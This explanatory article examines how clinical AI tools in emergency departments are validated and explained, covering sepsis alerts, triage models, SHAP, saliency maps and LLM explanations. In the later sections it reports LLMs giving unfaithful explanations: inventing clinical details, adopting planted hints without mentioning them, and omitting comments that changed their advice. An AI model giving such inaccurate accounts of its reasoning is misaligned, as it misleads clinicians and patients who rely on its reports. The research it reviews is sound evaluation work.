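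Dutta and colleagues also tested for leakage. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, discarding predictions made after an order for cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC. This is weak evidence against leakage, because they had set the start of sepsis at the first culture or antibiotic, which left few predictions to discard. When they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC fell to 0.75. Some leakage may remain, since the revised model's inputs still include medications.

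A model may warn of sepsis before it begins, but later than a careful doctor would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start them 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At the threshold that Dutta and colleagues highlight, the model's median warning came 3.4 hours before sepsis began. This comparison is only suggestive, because studies time the start of sepsis differently and clinicians who read a vignette in a sepsis survey are likely to suspect sepsis early.

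### The patients behind a good average

The AUC of 0.89 comes from comparing septic patients with other patients, and most of those comparisons are easy. In the Massachusetts data, 68% of the encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and almost none of those patients had sepsis. Telling a septic patient from someone with a sprained ankle raises the AUC but doesn't help a doctor much.

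Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of all sepsis cases, the AUC was only 0.75. It was 0.74 for patients at ESI level 1 and 0.95 for those at level 4. Nearly one in five level-1 patients had sepsis, but they made up only 0.6% of encounters, so even a complete failure in this group would hardly have changed the overall AUC.

A model can also have a good AUC in a subgroup but a very high miss rate. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model without local retraining on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. They used Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 for all patients.

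| Age | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

The model was best at telling septic from non-septic patients among young adults, yet it missed the largest share of sepsis cases in that group, 35 of 54. Sepsis is rare at that age, so even a septic 25-year-old tends to get a modest score. With so few cases, the true sensitivity for young adults could be from about 24% to 49%, still well below the 62% for all ages. The current threshold produces only about 60 false alarms in more than 7,000 young-adult stays, so there is room to lower it for this group and catch more cases.

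### Shortcuts and missing cases in scans and ECGs

Classifiers that read images can also fail by learning a shortcut, a feature that often accompanies the disease in the training data but isn't part of it. The usual example is a chest X-ray classifier for a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. If many of the collapsed lungs in the training data already have drains, the classifier may learn to detect the tube.

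Suppose a test set contains 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 80 of which show chest drains. The classifier flags 76 of the 80 with drains, but only 8 of the 20 without. Its overall sensitivity is 84%, but it is only 40% for patients who have just arrived at an emergency department, because they don't have drains yet. A test at another hospital might not expose the problem, because doctors there use drains too. To find it, researchers have to score the X-rays with and without drains separately.

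The share of blocked coronary arteries that an ECG classifier misses depends on which blockages the test set includes. Many blockages cause a change in the tracing called ST elevation, but some do not. For example, if a classifier flagged 67 of 70 blockages with ST elevation and 15 of 30 without it, it would miss 4% of cases in a test set limited to the first group and 18% in one that included both.

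The records may also omit the harder cases. To confirm a blockage, doctors inject dye into the arteries and take X-rays, and they do this soonest for patients with the classic ECG change. If a patient without that change never has the procedure, a study may record the artery as open. It would then count a missed blockage as a correct answer and a detected one as a false alarm. A reliable test therefore needs follow-up evidence, such as later scans or blood tests, for patients whose ECGs looked harmless.

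Similar problems affect CT. A large bleed in the brain is much easier to detect than a thin layer of blood along the skull, so a test set full of large bleeds makes a classifier look safer than it is. A correct "no bleeding" result doesn't rule out a stroke, because most strokes come from a blocked artery and an ordinary CT scan may show little in the first hours. Software that searches for a blocked artery on a scan with dye may cover only the largest arteries. A hospital therefore needs the software's miss rate for all strokes that could benefit from urgent treatment, as well as for those it was built to find.

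### One AUC, many miss rates

Triage classifiers try to predict which patients will become critically ill from any cause, whereas sepsis alerts, ECG readers and scan readers each look for one kind of problem. Ashour (2026) published a systematic review of 27 studies of triage technology in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Four of the studies that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults were similar enough to combine, and their pooled AUC was 0.874.

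The 95% confidence interval, 0.845 to 0.898, describes the uncertainty about the average across such studies. The prediction interval, 0.803 to 0.922, estimates the range for a new study, so it is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how a model might do with its own patients. That range is also uncertain because it is based on only four studies.

The review found that studies often failed to report calibration or performance at particular thresholds, and that few had tested their models at other hospitals. Without a threshold, an AUC gives little indication of how many patients a model will miss. The table applies an AUC of 0.874 to the department from the first section, with 10,000 visits and 300 critical patients. It assumes that the scores of critical and non-critical patients follow two bell curves of equal width.

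| Specificity at the chosen threshold | Critical patients missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 153 (51%) | 485 | 23% |
| 90% | 110 (37%) | 970 | 16% |
| 80% | 65 (22%) | 1,940 | 11% |
| 60% | 26 (9%) | 3,880 | 7% |

All four rows describe the same model, so a vendor could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.874 whether the model missed half of the critical patients or one in eleven. The prediction interval adds to the uncertainty. At a specificity of 90%, the model would miss about 159 of the 300 patients at the interval's lower end (AUC 0.803) and about 70 at its upper end (0.922).

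In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI models had AUCs 0.065 to 0.120 higher than conventional triage. Ashour also projected that, per 10,000 visits, AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critical patients but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. That would be a good trade compared with the one in the table, where moving from 90% to 80% specificity finds 45 more patients but adds 970 false alarms. However, the table changes the threshold of a single model, while Ashour compares AI with existing triage. The projection also relies on assumed thresholds, which the studies tend not to report, and Ashour doesn't present it as evidence of what hospitals have achieved.

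### What false alarms do to true ones

Lowering the threshold helps only if staff respond to the extra alerts. Suppose nurses follow up 98% of the 632 alerts at the strictest setting in the table. They then respond to 144 of the 147 critical patients flagged. At a specificity of 80%, they receive 2,175 alerts, nearly nine in ten of them false. If they follow up only 60% of these, they respond to 141 of the 235 critical patients flagged, slightly fewer than at the strictest setting despite over 1,500 more alerts.

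Those response rates are invented, but clinicians do become less responsive when most alerts are false or about something they already know, which is called alert fatigue. Kamran and colleagues cite a suggestion that about 60% of alerts should be correct for staff to find them useful. In the 2026 validation, at most 26% were correct at any of the four health systems.

Even the 26% figure overstates the model's performance, because it counts patients rather than alerts. In most validations, researchers take each patient's highest score and check whether sepsis followed. But staff see repeated scores, and one patient can trigger several alerts long before becoming ill, or without ever becoming ill. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the model by patient, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alarms for every true one. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every true one, when they checked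 hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

Other researchers found a smaller drop. Wong and colleagues (2026) report AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over the next 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 over eight hours. Their models were retrained locally, which probably helped. The method of analysis may also matter. In Tuttle's data, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, and scores were also highest at the start. Pooling all hours raises the AUC of a model that gives high scores early in the stay, even if those scores don't distinguish the new arrivals who will become septic from the rest. Tuttle and colleagues removed this effect by comparing patients at the same point in their stays, but their study is a preprint and covers only 11 weeks. Wong and colleagues' results still imply 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following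 12 hours.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the load. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing them for eight hours after each alert would greatly reduce their number but make the remaining ones no more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same rule lowered their hourly AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance, because an early false alarm often silenced a later alert that would have been right. That figure may exaggerate the harm, since it treats patients whose alerts are muted as if nobody were watching them. Muting the second alert does little harm if the nurse examined the patient after the first and kept checking, but if she dismissed the first as a false alarm, she will get no second warning when the patient's blood pressure starts to fall.

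## Do explanations report what the model did?

An alert system can list reasons beside a score, such as a fast pulse and low blood pressure, to help a nurse who has seen many false alarms decide whether the next one is real. These reasons are often post-hoc, so they can be wrong even when the score is right. Faithful reasons, which identify what actually produced the score, can expose an error. For example, a doctor could discount an alert for a collapsed lung if she learned that the classifier had reacted to a chest drain. Unfaithful reasons may persuade her to act on a bad score or dismiss a good one.

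### Dividing a risk score among its inputs

Feature attribution methods give each input a share of the model's output. Lundberg and Lee proposed one of the best-known, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the prediction. The share of input i is

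φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when it is given only the inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in the output when input i is added to S. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

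Suppose a model with no data about a patient estimates her risk of becoming critically ill at 5%. Its estimate is 15% with only her fast pulse as input, 10% with only her low blood pressure, and 40% with both. The two inputs have two possible orderings, each with a weight of one half.

| Order in which the model learns the facts | Added by pulse | Added by pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
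| Pressure first | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 15 |

The shares add up to 35 percentage points, the difference between 5% and 40%. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes this additivity as the defining property of this class of methods. Additivity makes the result easy to display as a row of bars.

On their own, the two signs add 10 and 5 points. The other 20 points appear only when both are present, and the Shapley rule gives half of them to each sign, so the bars don't show that most of the added risk comes from the combination. A second model with no interaction might give 25% for the pulse alone, 20% for the pressure alone and 40% for both, and its Shapley values would also be 20 and 15.

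The difference matters if the nurse discovers that the blood pressure cuff had slipped and the pressure is normal. She might subtract the 15 points and conclude that the risk is 25%. That would be correct for the second model, but the first would give 15%. Some versions of SHAP can estimate interactions separately, but a display with one bar per input doesn't show them.

The values also don't show whether 40% is the right risk. Even if only 8% of such patients become critically ill, the calculation will still divide the same 35 points between the same two signs. In a recent editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) make the general point that a persuasive explanation may provide little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

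Two practical problems can make the shares themselves wrong. First, the number of groups doubles with each input, from 1,024 for ten inputs to about 70 trillion for 46, so software has to approximate the shares. Second, most models need a value for every input, so to represent "knowing only the pulse", software commonly fills in the other inputs with values from other patients. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the original general-purpose approximations assume that inputs are independent and the model is linear. Vital signs are not independent, so the software may combine one patient's upper blood pressure reading of 80 with another's lower reading of 95 and base part of the explanation on this impossible combination.

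### A triage model with plausible explanations

Song and colleagues used simpler methods in their study of 133,198 Korean visits. Besides permutation importance, the shuffling method that ranked pain first, they drew partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one input varies and the others stay the same. The predicted probability of the two most urgent levels was higher with more pain, older age, and very low or very high blood pressure. The researchers took this to confirm that the model had learned medically sensible relationships.

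The pain result is hard to interpret because many of the sickest patients were probably unable to report pain. At least three-quarters of patients at level 1 had a recorded pain score of zero, and the median was zero at level 2 and 4 at level 3. A zero may mean that the patient feels fine or that he is unconscious. The model may use a zero very differently in these two cases, depending on the patient's other readings, but an average over both kinds of patient can't show whether it does.

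Permutation importance has a similar weakness in this study. The researchers calculated two extra inputs from the vital signs: mean arterial pressure and the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure (the upper reading). A patient with a heart rate of 120 and a systolic pressure of 80 has a shock index of 1.5. If shuffling changes the systolic pressure to 140 but leaves the shock index at 1.5, the model still has a strong sign of low pressure. The model's agreement with staff therefore falls less than it would if all the information about blood pressure were removed, so the method probably understates how much the model relies on blood pressure.

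The model also made many errors even though its plots looked sensible. It chose a less urgent level than staff in 21.7% of cases. It had no information about the patient's complaint, and the researchers mention that it could miss a stroke patient who has normal vital signs but slurred speech. No attribution method would warn the nurse of that, because it can only divide the prediction among the inputs the model received. For the woman with the torn aorta, it might show that her pain score raised her predicted risk and her normal blood pressure lowered it, but the word "tearing" would not appear.

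Choosing a random forest also reduced accuracy somewhat, with a weighted kappa of 0.434 compared with 0.476 for XGBoost. The same post-hoc methods would have worked on either model.

### Heat maps and the tests they fail

For a scan or an X-ray, the explanation is usually a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the classifier. Many methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a classifier as simple as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two pixels, these amounts are given by the weights w₁ and w₂, so replacing the weights with random numbers should change the map.

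In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. For example, a network trained on randomly labelled X-rays can't have learned to recognise a collapsed lung, so if its map still neatly outlines the lung, the map is probably tracing edges in the image. Some methods produced much the same map despite these changes, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

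Failing the randomisation test is less conclusive than it first seemed, because the result depends on the images and the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed the test on images with two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. It highlighted the right object, and its map looked different from that of a random network. A pass would not prove much about a chest X-ray either, because nobody knows what the correct map for a real classifier looks like.

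Researchers have also compared heat maps with areas that radiologists marked on chest X-rays. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that the maps, which some clinics already use for quality assurance, were consistently worse than human radiologists at locating disease. The gap was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes. The classifier detected tubes and other devices very well (AUC 0.97), but the hottest point of the map fell on the device in only 36% of the X-rays that contained one.

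These results show that a doctor can't rely on the maps to find a lesion, but the maps may still be faithful, because the classifier may have used some other part of the image. If it detects a collapsed lung from the chest drain, a faithful map will highlight the drain and score badly against the radiologist's outline. A map that highlighted the lung would score well but hide the classifier's reliance on the drain.

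Even a faithful saliency map shows only which parts of an image the classifier used, not how it used them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a husky. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same, so neither explained why the network chose "Siberian husky". Similarly, a bright patch on the map of a head scan could mean that the classifier found blood there or that it found none.

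### When two methods disagree

A hospital could run several attribution methods and trust what they have in common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, examined how often they agree. The team interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said that they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared most about which inputs came out on top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers turned these concerns into measures, the simplest of which is

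feature agreement = inputs in both top-k lists / k

For example, one method may rank a patient's pulse, blood pressure and age as the top three inputs, in that order, while another ranks blood pressure first, age second and temperature third. Two of the three inputs match, so feature agreement is 0.67. Rank agreement is zero because it also requires inputs to have the same position in both lists, and neither shared input does.

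Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. One was LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed about which regions mattered, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001 with each other.

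None of the data were medical, so the rates may not carry over to an emergency department. But the study suggests that disagreement grows with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model, which would be a problem for a model that uses whole patient records.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Suppose a model's predicted risk rises with the pulse up to 130 and then levels off. For a patient with a pulse of 150, a method that measures the effect of a slight change will give the pulse a score of zero, while one that compares 150 with a normal pulse will give it a large score. A nurse who sees a single bar labelled "pulse" can't tell which of these it shows. In 86% of their responses to a follow-up exercise, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle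 the disagreement.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree. That would make displays less confusing, but it changes the model to fit the methods, and two methods that share an assumption can agree because both make the same mistake.

### False hope, and the case for readable models

Supporters of explainable AI hope it will help staff trust a model, make its decisions transparent and reduce bias. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to do any of this for decisions about individual patients. A doctor has to decide whether to believe a particular score, and because of the failures described above, she can't tell whether its explanation is faithful. The paper recommends thorough validation, inside and outside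 the hospital where the model was built, as a more direct way to reach the same goals.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) raise the related worry that the opaque model still makes the decision and something else produces the explanation afterwards. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they say the user may gain only "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works.

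Rudin agrees about post-hoc explanations but concludes instead that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Her central argument is that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, the user can't know whether a given patient belongs to the other 10%, and so can't fully trust either the explanation or the model. Even an explanation that matched every prediction could misreport how the model works, because it might reach the same outputs from different inputs.

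This argument is strongest against explanations meant to represent the whole model. A narrower statement can be incomplete and still exactly true. In the earlier example, "with normal blood pressure, the model would have given 15%" is a fact about the model that anyone can check by running it again. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022), on the other side of the debate, similarly argues that explanations need to be sufficient for a particular clinical situation, not exhaustive. But a short explanation still has to be true, and most attribution displays don't give the nurse such a simple way to check.

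Rudin also disputes the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate. She reports that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age and vital signs, once researchers have prepared the data carefully. For images, she claims only that researchers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Triage notes are probably harder still, since much of their value lies in free text that no short formula can use.

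Readable models also help when the nurse has information that the model doesn't use. If a patient takes beta-blockers, which slow the heart, a normal pulse is less reassuring than usual. With a points score, she can see that the pulse contributed no points and allow for the drug. She may not be able to tell whether an opaque model has already taken the drug into account.

The HEART score for chest pain shows both the benefit and its limit. Suppose the woman with the torn aorta gets one point for her age, one for high blood pressure and none for her ECG, her troponin or a history that doesn't sound like a heart attack. Her total of 2 out of 10 counts as low risk, so the score misses a deadly illness, but a doctor who reads the five items can see that none of them concerns the aorta. The points for history are harder to check because they depend on a clinician's judgement of how suspicious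 the story sounds, and that judgement is no easier to inspect than a neural network.

### Why asthma looked protective

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system, whose rules people could read, had learned the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

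In the data, asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there was effective. A model that used this pattern to send them home would have deprived them of that treatment.

The researchers concluded that the neural network had almost certainly also learned that asthma was protective. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what else it had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could find the weight for asthma and change it.

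Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, using a readable model that gave up less accuracy. It adds together a separate curve for each input and a small number of terms for pairs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added, and β₀ is the starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve a doctor can look at, such as risk against age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. Unlike a Shapley display, these plots show interactions separately and represent the model's actual calculation. The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. These small differences support Rudin's claim for structured data, though the comparison did not include a modern neural network.

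The new model also associated asthma with lower risk, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said the old neural network had probably learned the same pattern for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed in the 1990s because the rule-based system hadn't produced rules about them. Reading a simple model therefore reveals only some of the hazards in a complex model trained on the same data.

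Other curves reflected how people had kept the records. For 91% of patients the heart rate was recorded as zero, a code for "normal or not measured", and there were no values between 40 and 120. If an emergency department had entered a true heart rate of 80, it would have given the model a value that did not appear in its training data.

The case poses a problem for Ghassemi and colleagues' preference for validation. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model that predicts 5% is accurate at every hospital that sends them to intensive care, so it would pass an outside test despite the dangerous rule. The error would show up only after doctors acted on the predictions. To catch it earlier, someone had to look at what the model had learned and recognise that it made no medical sense.

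Finding the asthma pattern did not necessarily require a readable model. Shapley values for many asthma patients would probably have shown that asthma lowered the neural network's predictions, and a developer could have investigated before anyone used the network. Post-hoc methods therefore seem more useful to developers searching for suspicious patterns across thousands of patients than to a nurse deciding about one. Developers can miss a pattern in either kind of model, but with an opaque model it is harder to know when the search is complete.

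Correcting a bad rule also takes more than deleting it. Setting the asthma term to zero makes the model treat asthma as irrelevant, although it is dangerous in a patient with pneumonia. Researchers can't estimate the right value from the records, because almost all the asthma patients received the extra care. If they instead remove asthma and retrain, the model may pick up the same pattern from wheezing, another input. The asthma rule was easy to spot because any doctor would find it absurd, but a curve that was wrong by a few points in a plausible direction could stay in the model for years.

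### Invented details in chatbots' reasons

An LLM can explain its answer without a separate method, and its fluent explanation can look like a direct account of how it reached that answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that researchers use "faithful" in two senses when they test these explanations. In the older sense, a text is faithful if the input supports it. In the sense used so far in this section, an explanation is faithful if it reflects the process behind the answer.

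*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) tested the first kind by comparing ChatGPT Health's answers, taken from the Mount Sinai team's data, with those of four small open-source models. ChatGPT Health chose an accepted level of urgency most often, in 84.6% of cases, but 69.2% of its explanations contained clinical details that were not in the patient's message. The researchers call this substantial fabrication.

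The sample was only 39 cases, each given in a symptoms-only version and a version with vital signs, examination findings and test results. Of the 78 answers, 66 were correct and 54 had explanations flagged for fabrication. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the fabrication rate would be about 59% to 79%, but it should be wider because each case produced two answers. Accuracy was also scored leniently, because the answer key accepted either "within 24 to 48 hours" or "go to the emergency department now" for 28 of the 78 answers.

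The broad definition of fabrication raises a larger doubt. A single small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged every explanation and flagged any clinical detail beyond the patient's own words. Its instructions did not distinguish invented test results from reasonable inferences or warnings about what might happen next. A triage explanation could therefore be flagged for telling a patient to watch for confusion.

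The paper offers two explanations by another model, Mistral 7B, as evidence that the judge works. In one, Mistral plainly invented an elevated clotting test that the patient had never mentioned. In the other, it suggested postpartum depression in a 29-year-old father of a six-week-old baby and referred to hormonal changes. The paper labels this biologically impossible, but men can become depressed after the birth of a child, so only the reference to hormonal changes looks doubtful. The judge rated just 52.6% of ChatGPT Health's explanations as logically supporting the level the chatbot had chosen, which seems low enough to raise questions about the judge as well as the chatbot.

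ChatGPT Health's explanations passed the check in 51.3% of the symptoms-only cases and 10.3% of those with full clinical data. The extra data raised its accuracy by 15.4 percentage points, so it apparently used them well. It may have invented more when it had more to discuss, or the judge may have flagged sound interpretations of the results, such as calling a listed value dangerously high. Longer explanations also have more room for error. When the researchers limited Gemma 2 9B to two or three sentences, its pass rate rose from 43.6% to 74.4% with little change in accuracy.

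The 69.2% is best read as the share of explanations that went beyond the message. Physicians would need to read the 54 flagged answers to find out how many contain harmful inventions.

An explanation could also pass this check and still be misleading. In the Mount Sinai test, a relative's comment that played down the symptoms shifted ChatGPT Health towards less urgent advice. If the explanation for such an answer cited only symptoms the patient had reported, the judge would find nothing invented, even though the explanation left out the comment that changed the advice.

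### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

An LLM produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. Reasoning that it writes before its answer, known as a chain of thought, can therefore affect the answer, but an explanation it gives afterwards, when a nurse asks why, cannot. To find out whether a chain of thought did affect the answer, researchers have to change something and run the model again. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this point in criticizing checklists that grade only the text, since reasoning can be correct and complete without having caused the answer.

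*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When the researchers added a hint that a particular wrong option was correct, ChatGPT chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

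In an emergency department, the hint might be a line in a referral letter, such as "probable muscle strain". If a model adopts that suggestion and then justifies it from the symptoms, its answer looks to the doctor like a second opinion but only repeats the suggestion in the letter.

A reply cited in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the steps it does write down may still have contributed to its answer. That is a fair objection to calling the whole explanation false, but it doesn't help the doctor much, because she would most want to know about the omitted influence. A subtler influence had little effect on the models. When the correct option was always B in the worked examples, they wrongly chose B in no more than 2% of the test questions.

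Afolabi and colleagues also removed single reasoning steps from the material and asked again. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the other steps played no part in the answer, because good arguments often contain more support than they need. Sudden tearing pain, a weak pulse in one arm and a widened aorta on an X-ray all point to a dissection, and removing any one of them would not change the diagnosis.

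The paper also reports that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, and treats this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But the two rates apply to very different numbers of questions. ChatGPT had answered 92 questions correctly and eight incorrectly. Its published results imply that removing a step made about 5% of the right answers wrong and corrected about a third of the wrong ones, or roughly five answers lost and three gained per 100 questions. Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models, as one would expect if the steps contributed something to the answers.

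In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 14 models and about 364,000 answers to medical exam questions. They changed clinical details in the questions, such as the patient's age, the severity of the illness or whether a finding was present. After 72.9% of these edits, the model did not mention the new detail in its reasoning and gave the same answer as before. For example, when they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute kind and recommended the same drug.

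That example is a clear failure, but many of the others may not be. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. So keeping the answer was usually right, and an explanation doesn't have to mention a detail that makes no difference. Meditron-7B scored best on this measure because it changed its answers often, but evidently not for good reasons, since it was also the least accurate model, with 24% of its answers correct.

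In a further experiment, the same team corrupted the model's written reasoning and asked it to continue from there. In another, they asked for an answer with no written reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same in both. In the first experiment, the model could still see the question and may have solved it from scratch. Together, the results suggest that the models could answer most of these questions without the reasoning they displayed. However, most of the models were small, and exam questions often depend on recalling a single fact.

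Triage seems to be different, at least for some models. When Marimuthu and colleagues limited explanations to two or three sentences, DeepSeek-R1 7B's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 29.5%, while Mistral 7B's rose from 59.0% to 74.4%. In Young and Matthews's audit, asking for step-by-step reasoning led Gemini to assign level 1 to almost every patient. The text clearly affected the answers in these cases, often for the worse. But text can influence an answer without fully explaining it, and none of these studies tested whether the stated reasons for a triage level were the ones that determined it.

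A nurse can still use a model's written reasons to catch some errors by checking whether the facts are in the record and whether they support the urgency level. The ChatGPT Health reply that named signs of respiratory failure and advised waiting would fail the second check, however the model arrived at it. Omissions are harder to catch. If a chatbot lowers the urgency of the woman's back pain because her husband blames a pulled muscle, but its explanation mentions only her normal pulse, the nurse could reread the explanation without finding the problem. She would be more likely to find it by sending the same message without the husband's comment and comparing the two answers.

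## Reading the model's internal state

A chatbot's written reasons can leave out what influenced its answer, so researchers have also looked at the numbers a model calculates between receiving a message and answering it. If those numbers reliably indicated danger when the answer did not, software could alert a nurse or correct the answer.

### Hidden states, probes and steering

An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer uses. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that anyone can download, has 28 layers, and each hidden state contains 3,584 numbers. A token's hidden state can reflect only that token and the ones before it.

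A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states. They take messages that physicians have labelled as dangerous or harmless, record the model's hidden states, and fit

P(danger) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w contains a weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. If the probe also works on messages outside its training data, the information is decodable, meaning a simple formula can extract it.

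Steering changes the hidden state h while the model is running. Researchers choose a direction v, often the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of cases, and replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, 2 and 1, and the probe calculates 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 1, which σ turns into a 73% probability of danger. Steering raises the first number to 4, and the probe's probability rises to 98%. But if the later layers use only the second number to choose the advice, the advice stays the same. The first number could still correlate with danger, for example because it is high whenever the message contains the word "tearing".

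The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts them into a longer list of features, f, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

f = ReLU(W h + c), h ≈ V f + d

W, V, c and d are learned in training, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Training also keeps most features at zero for any given token. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it most, such as names of symptoms. They can also steer the model by fixing the feature's value.

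### A probe that outperformed the model's answers

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on 400 short cases. A physician wrote half of them, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged that 144 of the 400 cases contained a hazard. Many of the hazards were emergencies or dangerous drug combinations, but 21 concerned privacy.

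Software searched Qwen 2.5 7B's free-text answers for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe on one of its later layers had an AUC of 0.982.

Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between what a probe could read from the model's internal state and what the model answered. They subtracted the answers' sensitivity (45%) from the probe's AUC (98%), although the two measure different things. A fairer comparison uses accuracy, which was 96% for the probe and 70% for the answers.

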